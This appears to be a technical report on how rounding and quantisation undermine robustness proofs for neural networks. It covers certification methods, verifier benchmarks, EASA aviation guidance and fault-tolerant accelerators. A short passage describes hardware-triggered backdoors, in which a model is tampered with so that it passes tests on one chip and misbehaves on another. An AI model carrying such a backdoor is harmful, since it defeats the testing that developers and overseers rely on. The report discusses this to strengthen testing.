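These networks were built to deceive, so they don't show how often an honest developer would get a false certificate. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides better evidence on that. The method in the title finds a number K, the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between two inputs. It certifies an input if

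m > Kε

Here ε limits the overall (Euclidean) distance between two images, not the change at each pixel. One existing certifier of this type does its own calculations in exact fractions, and its code has been formally proven correct. Because K overestimates the network's sensitivity, the certificates might have had enough margin to remain valid despite the chip's rounding.

They don't always. Murray found false certificates for all three image networks on which the certifier's developers had tested it. The distances at which they occur depend on the number format:

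| Format in which the network runs | Distances ε with false certificates |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

Developers normally certify these networks for distances between 0.141 and 0.3. At those distances, Murray's search found no false certificate for any ordinary test image in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), so an honest developer who uses FP32 can probably rely on these certificates. The safety margin is much smaller in FP16, where false certificates occur at distances thousands of times larger than in FP32. Murray didn't report results for 8-bit or 4-bit formats.

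The result also depends on the network. When Murray altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates for ordinary test images were false. The certifier couldn't detect this because the networks had hardly changed in exact arithmetic.

Murray's solution is to calculate a limit D on how much rounding can change the margin, for every input within the distance ε. In simplified form, the test becomes

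m > Kε + D

The new certifier rejects all the false certificates that Murray found. It takes milliseconds per input and has processed a test set of 500,000 cases. ERAN, an older tool that also allows for rounding, loses most of its certificates on most of the same networks in FP32 and is more than ten times slower.

Murray's certifier handles only fully connected networks with ReLU. Its formula for D also assumes that the chip rounds the result of every operation to the nearest representable value, which Nvidia's matrix units don't do. A proof for those units would need a D based on bit-accurate models of them.

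### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. General-purpose software verifiers can already analyze floating-point numbers in C programs. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems with known answers, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

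On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. CBMC solved the most, 371, but also reported 121 errors that didn't exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe. ESBMC solved 162 and gave no wrong verdicts. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they ran its unmodified competition version, as they did with the other verifiers.

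Network size was the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems with a single layer, 3% of those with small control networks, and none of those with networks that predict how a physical system will move. By contrast, verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic can handle networks with over a million neurons. Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

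For functions with a single 32-bit input, Manino and colleagues found the right answer without a verifier by running the function on all of the roughly four billion possible inputs. With two inputs, there are about 18 billion billion combinations.

### Proofs for quantised networks

Integer networks are easier to verify in one respect. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the accumulator doesn't overflow, so verification doesn't require knowing the order in which the chip adds. Such networks also run in products where safety matters. For example, Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks.

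The first complete method for networks with more than one bit per number came from Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020). It writes the network's calculation as a formula over individual bits:

(x′ is within ε of x) and (y is the network's output for x′) and (y gives a different answer)

A program called an SMT solver then looks for bits that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they encode an image that changes the network's answer. If it proves that none exist, the network is robust at x.

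Integer sums can be reordered, so the team made the solver faster by splitting each long sum into two halves, and those into halves again. This cut the median time for one image on a 6-bit network from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes.

Giacobbe and colleagues also asked whether a proof at one bit width holds at another. It need not, because rounding doesn't always move a number in the same direction. Take 5/16, or 0.3125, and suppose that a network raises an alarm when this number exceeds 0.3:

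| Bits after the binary point | Rounded value | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | No |
| 3 | 0.375 | Yes |
| Exact | 0.3125 | Yes |

Here the versions with one and three bits agree with the exact calculation, but the version with two bits doesn't. A developer who tested the first and last versions might wrongly assume the one between them was safe.

The team then verified an MNIST network with 890 neurons at five bit widths, and compared the results for 244 images with a verifier that assumes real numbers:

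| Bits | Median time per image | Accuracy | Robust in exact arithmetic but not on the chip | Robust on the chip but not in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 25% at six bits is less serious than it looks, because at least 18 of those 25 points come from images that the 6-bit network gets wrong even without any change, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. The 8-bit result is more relevant to real products, and there about 3% of the images had a proof that was valid in exact arithmetic but didn't hold for the quantized network. Some images were also robust at seven bits but not at nine or ten.

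The same method can prove properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and calculated the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students who were identical except for gender. The difference was 15 points at ten bits and 22 at six. The average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the change.

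In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) made the method much faster. On a 6-bit network with 52,650 weights and offsets, the median time to check an image, counting only finished checks, fell from about 47 minutes to 5 seconds. The faster method finished checking every image when pixels could change by one step, but only 56% of images when they could change by four.

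They also argued that quantised networks are fundamentally harder to verify than networks over real numbers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) corrects this. If the number of bits is fixed, both problems are NP-complete, so they are in the same class of difficulty. Verifying quantised networks is harder when the number of bits can vary and the property is written in a richer language that can refer to individual bits. Quantisation alone is therefore no reason to expect verifiers for these networks to always lag behind those for real-valued networks.

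### Where the tests have to run

A proof about a network holds only for the arithmetic it assumes. Jia and Rinard therefore want sound verifiers to come with a statement of which implementations their results cover. For an integer chip, this statement needs only the bit widths, the rounding rule and the accumulator size. For a GPU service it is much longer, because the order of addition can change with the batch. Batch-invariant kernels would keep that order fixed, and the proof would then have to follow it.

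Developers can't get this kind of certainty from chips that tolerate random errors. Practical soundness requires a proof to hold for every output that could occur, and bell-shaped analogue noise has no upper limit. Developers could at best prove that a wrong answer is improbable.

Verification methods are also still far from being able to handle language models. Llama 3.1 8B has about 150,000 times as many weights as the network that Henzinger and colleagues verified. Developers of models that size have to rely on tests, and a test result, like a proof, applies only to the arithmetic used.

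Someone can also tamper with a model so that it behaves differently after quantisation or on a chosen chip. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the attack on a chosen chip. A model from an outside supplier could therefore pass every test on a developer's workstation and still fail in use. Developers should run the final safety tests on the deployed build, with every type of chip and the batch sizes used in deployment, and repeat them whenever any of these changes.

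## Accelerators in aircraft and satellites: what certification asks

Aviation regulators are drafting rules under which developers would have to retest a neural network on the chip that runs it in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the process in detail in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It is not binding, but EASA can already refer to it when a company applies for approval.

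### From the trained model to the inference model

EASA distinguishes between the trained model, which comes out of the learning process, and the inference model, which runs on the target platform. Developers get from one to the other in three steps:

1. Conversion removes the parts that only training needs, turns the weights into constants and may save the model in another file format.
2. Optimisation adapts the model to the target chip, for example by switching to fixed-point numbers.
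3. Development turns the result into software, hardware or both.

Conversion shouldn't change the model's behaviour. Optimisation may change the outputs slightly, within tolerances the developers set beforehand. If optimisation changes the model's behaviour or performance, they have to return to the learning process and verify the model again there.

EASA's examples of possible optimisations include Winograd convolution, which gave Jia and Rinard more false robustness certificates than any other method they tried. Developers who use it must still show that the errors stay within their tolerances, but they set those tolerances themselves, so much depends on what they choose.

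### A collision-avoidance network in 8 bits

Suppose a small network receives five numbers about a nearby aircraft, including its distance and relative altitude. It scores three kinds of advice to the pilot: climb, descend or hold. The developers trained it in FP32 and want to run it in 8-bit integers on a low-power accelerator. Under EASA's objectives, they would have to work through these steps:

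| Step | EASA objective | What the developers record or show |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the trained model | LM-15 | Exactly which FP32 network they verified |
| Set requirements | IMP-01 | How far the 8-bit scores may differ from the FP32 scores, say by 0.05, and how quickly the network must answer |
| Convert and quantise | IMP-04 | Which tools they used, what each one changed, and that the scores stay within the tolerance |
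| Build the software and hardware | IMP-05 | That they followed the aviation standards for both |
| Check properties | IMP-06 | That the network still never advises a climb towards an aircraft just above |
| Compare platforms | IMP-07 | How the training computer differs from the test platform, unless they verify everything on the target chip |
| Repeat the tests | IMP-08 to IMP-10 | Performance on the same test data, and behaviour with noisy sensors and in adverse conditions |
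| Integrate | IMP-11 | That the network meets its requirements on the target chip, and then with the sensors connected |

With a tolerance of 0.05 per score, the top advice can change only if its margin is 0.1 or less. The developers can therefore examine each test encounter with a margin that small.

Rounding the inputs can also erase differences that affect the network's advice. If the chip stores relative altitude in steps of 10 metres, 8 bits cover −1,280 to 1,270 metres, and the relative altitudes of an aircraft 4 metres above and one 4 metres below both round to 0. The FP32 network can advise the pilot to descend when the other aircraft is above and climb when it is below, but the 8-bit network has to give the same advice in both cases. If the altitude sensor is only accurate to 30 metres, the distinction was probably meaningless, and the developers can argue that losing it is harmless.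 Otherwise they need finer steps or more training.

EASA asks developers to explain any difference between the two networks' performance figures, but the figures can match when gains in some cases offset losses in others. Developers therefore have to compare the networks case by case, and their tolerances should limit changes in the advice as well as in the scores.

EASA expects developers to need formal methods (mathematical proofs) for the property check, and these would have to cover the integer arithmetic. The network is small enough that developers could also test every input. Five 8-bit inputs have 256⁵, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. At 10 microseconds each, testing them all would take about 127 days on one accelerator, or a little over one day on 100. Five FP32 inputs have about 10⁴⁸ combinations, which is too many to test, so in this case integer arithmetic makes the network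 easier to verify.

EASA's guidance requires the property check, the repeated tests and the integration tests even when the inference model is bought from a supplier that has already verified it on a target platform.

### The joint standard ED-324 / ARP6983

Existing aviation standards assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they can't do for learned weights. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been working to close this gap. Its main standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave an earlier target of June 2026. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

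The draft standard is consistent with EASA's position on the target hardware. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, describe the standard's development process as a W, or two V's in a row. Developers design and validate the model in the first V, then implement it and verify it on the target hardware in the second. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues expect regulators to accept the standard as a way of complying with the coming rules.

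The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude any system above assurance level C, the middle of five levels, which is for failures that engineers class as major, below hazardous and catastrophic. A collision-avoidance network whose wrong advice could steer two aircraft into each other would probably rank above level C unless another system checked its advice, so its developers couldn't use the standard without such a check.

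The slides also state that supporting hardware, including graphics processors, is "treated as random hardware". This seems to mean that engineers estimate how often the hardware fails, as they would for a sensor. That approach suits bits flipped by radiation, but not rounding differences between the chip and the training computer, which occur every time. Developers would have to catch those differences in the second V, when they test on the target chip.

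EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment, which adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

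### An accelerator that engineers can inspect

Faure-Gignoux and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA chose the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) because its complete hardware description is public, so engineers can simulate its circuits and analyse them formally. VTA runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture and that is already common in aircraft. The aviation company Daedalean runs its image networks on an accelerator inspired by VTA.

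VTA's arithmetic is easy to reproduce. The chip multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32-bit accumulators. No product can exceed 16,384 in magnitude, so an accumulator can add 131,000 of them without overflowing. Up to that limit, every sum is exact regardless of the order of addition, so an ordinary computer can calculate the same bits. The chip then truncates the sums to 8 bits. If it keeps only the lowest eight, a sum of 300 becomes 44, so the software has to scale the sums down first.

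The main obstacle was the existing compiler, TVM, which turns a network into instructions for the chip. Aviation rules require engineers to trace those instructions back to the original network, but TVM transforms the network in so many ways that this is difficult. The team therefore wrote a new compiler that produces a separate output after each step, so engineers can check the steps one at a time.

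They tested it on LeNet-5, a five-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. Two simulators of the chip gave the expected result bit for bit. The calculation took 6,358 clock cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at 650 megahertz, not counting the time to load and store data, which could be considerable.

The project is still some way from a certified product. The team had to link the layers by hand, and an ordinary processor rearranged the data between some of them. They have not yet formally verified VTA's circuits. They also report no energy measurements, so the paper doesn't show how an inspectable design's energy use compares with a commercial one's.

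### Running each calculation twice

Radiation can flip bits in a chip, and this happens far more often in orbit than on the ground. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda et al., 2026) cites an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day for low orbits. The rate in the much higher geostationary orbit can reach 10⁻² during extreme solar events. The paper's design includes 128 kilobytes of shared memory, or about a million bits. One of those bits would flip about every five years at the first rate and every eight seconds at the second.

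A satellite may use the same chip for tasks with very different needs. An error in collision avoidance could destroy it, while an error in spotting clouds spoils one picture. Safe-NEureka is an accelerator that can switch between two modes. Its 16 processing elements form two halves. In performance mode, each half works on a different piece of the layer. In redundancy mode, the chip repeats these steps:

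1. Both halves receive the same inputs and weights, but one half works a clock cycle behind the other, so that a single disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both.
2. The chip compares the two results bit by bit.
3. If they match, it writes the result to memory. If they differ, it discards both and calculates that piece again.

Some protection stays on in both modes. The chip has three copies of its control circuits and uses the majority output. It also adds seven check bits to every 32 bits of data in memory, enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two.

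The team compared the design with NEureka, the unprotected accelerator it extends. The speed and efficiency figures are for one common type of convolutional layer:

| | NEureka | Safe-NEureka, performance mode | Safe-NEureka, redundancy mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.235 mm² | 0.271 mm² (+15%) | 0.271 mm² (+15%) |
| Change in speed | | −5% | −48% |
| Trillion operations per joule | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

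In simulations that injected faults into the circuits, redundancy mode reduced the number of faulty runs by 96%. The other figures also come from simulations of a finished layout, not from a manufactured chip.

The extra area is small because the second calculation uses multipliers that the chip already has. A conventional design with two permanent copies would need at least twice the area. The satellite also spends the extra energy only on tasks that need redundancy. If a tenth of the work runs in redundancy mode, the accelerator uses about 23% more energy than NEureka, compared with 111% more if all of it does.

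Running a calculation twice doesn't catch errors that both halves share. If 8-bit rounding turns "climb" into "descend", both halves will output "descend", so the developers still have to compare the 8-bit network with the FP32 one before launch. A permanent defect in one half would probably make the results differ however often the chip repeated the calculation. The chip records each mismatch, so software could detect such a defect.

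The method also requires two healthy halves to always give identical bits, which rules out analogue chips with random noise. Tedeschi and colleagues consider standard digital accelerators the best choice for critical space missions, partly because in-memory chips are less mature.

In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) propose a lower-overhead form of protection for devices that contain several accelerators. Their software measures how much faults in each layer reduce accuracy and takes this into account when assigning layers to accelerators. In simulations with five image networks, accuracy under faults was on average 9.81 percentage points higher than with an assignment that ignored faults. The networks took 2.38% longer to run and used 3.34% more energy. But the method removes only about 37% of the expected accuracy loss and doesn't detect errors, so it suits the cloud pictures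 better than collision avoidance.

### Commercial chips with unpublished designs

EASA's existing hardware guidance covers FPGAs and custom chips, but not GPUs and other AI accelerators. As examples of how these accelerators differ, EASA says that their parts can interfere with each other in very complex ways and that the order in which they process work may vary. In the second issue, EASA says GPUs "will require specific guidance to be developed".

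*Navigating Airworthiness Concerns with Deploying AI/ML Applications*, an industry paper, explains that regulators already have concerns about multicore processors and that GPUs amplify them. It suggests choosing an FPGA or other hardware that developers can certify. This may work for a small image network, but large language models need far more memory and computing power than such chips usually offer.

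Without the chip manufacturer's help, anyone can still set tolerances, list every change to an AI model and repeat the tests on the target chip. Proofs are harder, because the published models of Nvidia's and AMD's matrix units were inferred from tests and could still omit an undocumented case.

Operators can also run a calculation on two GPUs of the same type and compare the results, which uses about twice the energy. The results will match exactly only if the software fixes the order of addition. A comparison that allows small differences would not need a fixed order, but it would miss small errors.

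These aviation rules don't apply to chatbots in data centres, and an operator who adopted them voluntarily would have to adapt the tolerances. Two correct copies of a language model can produce different replies if two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores at a single step, so comparing whole replies would reject too many harmless changes. The operator could instead give both versions the same text and compare their scores for the next token, with stricter limits at points where the model could either refuse or comply.
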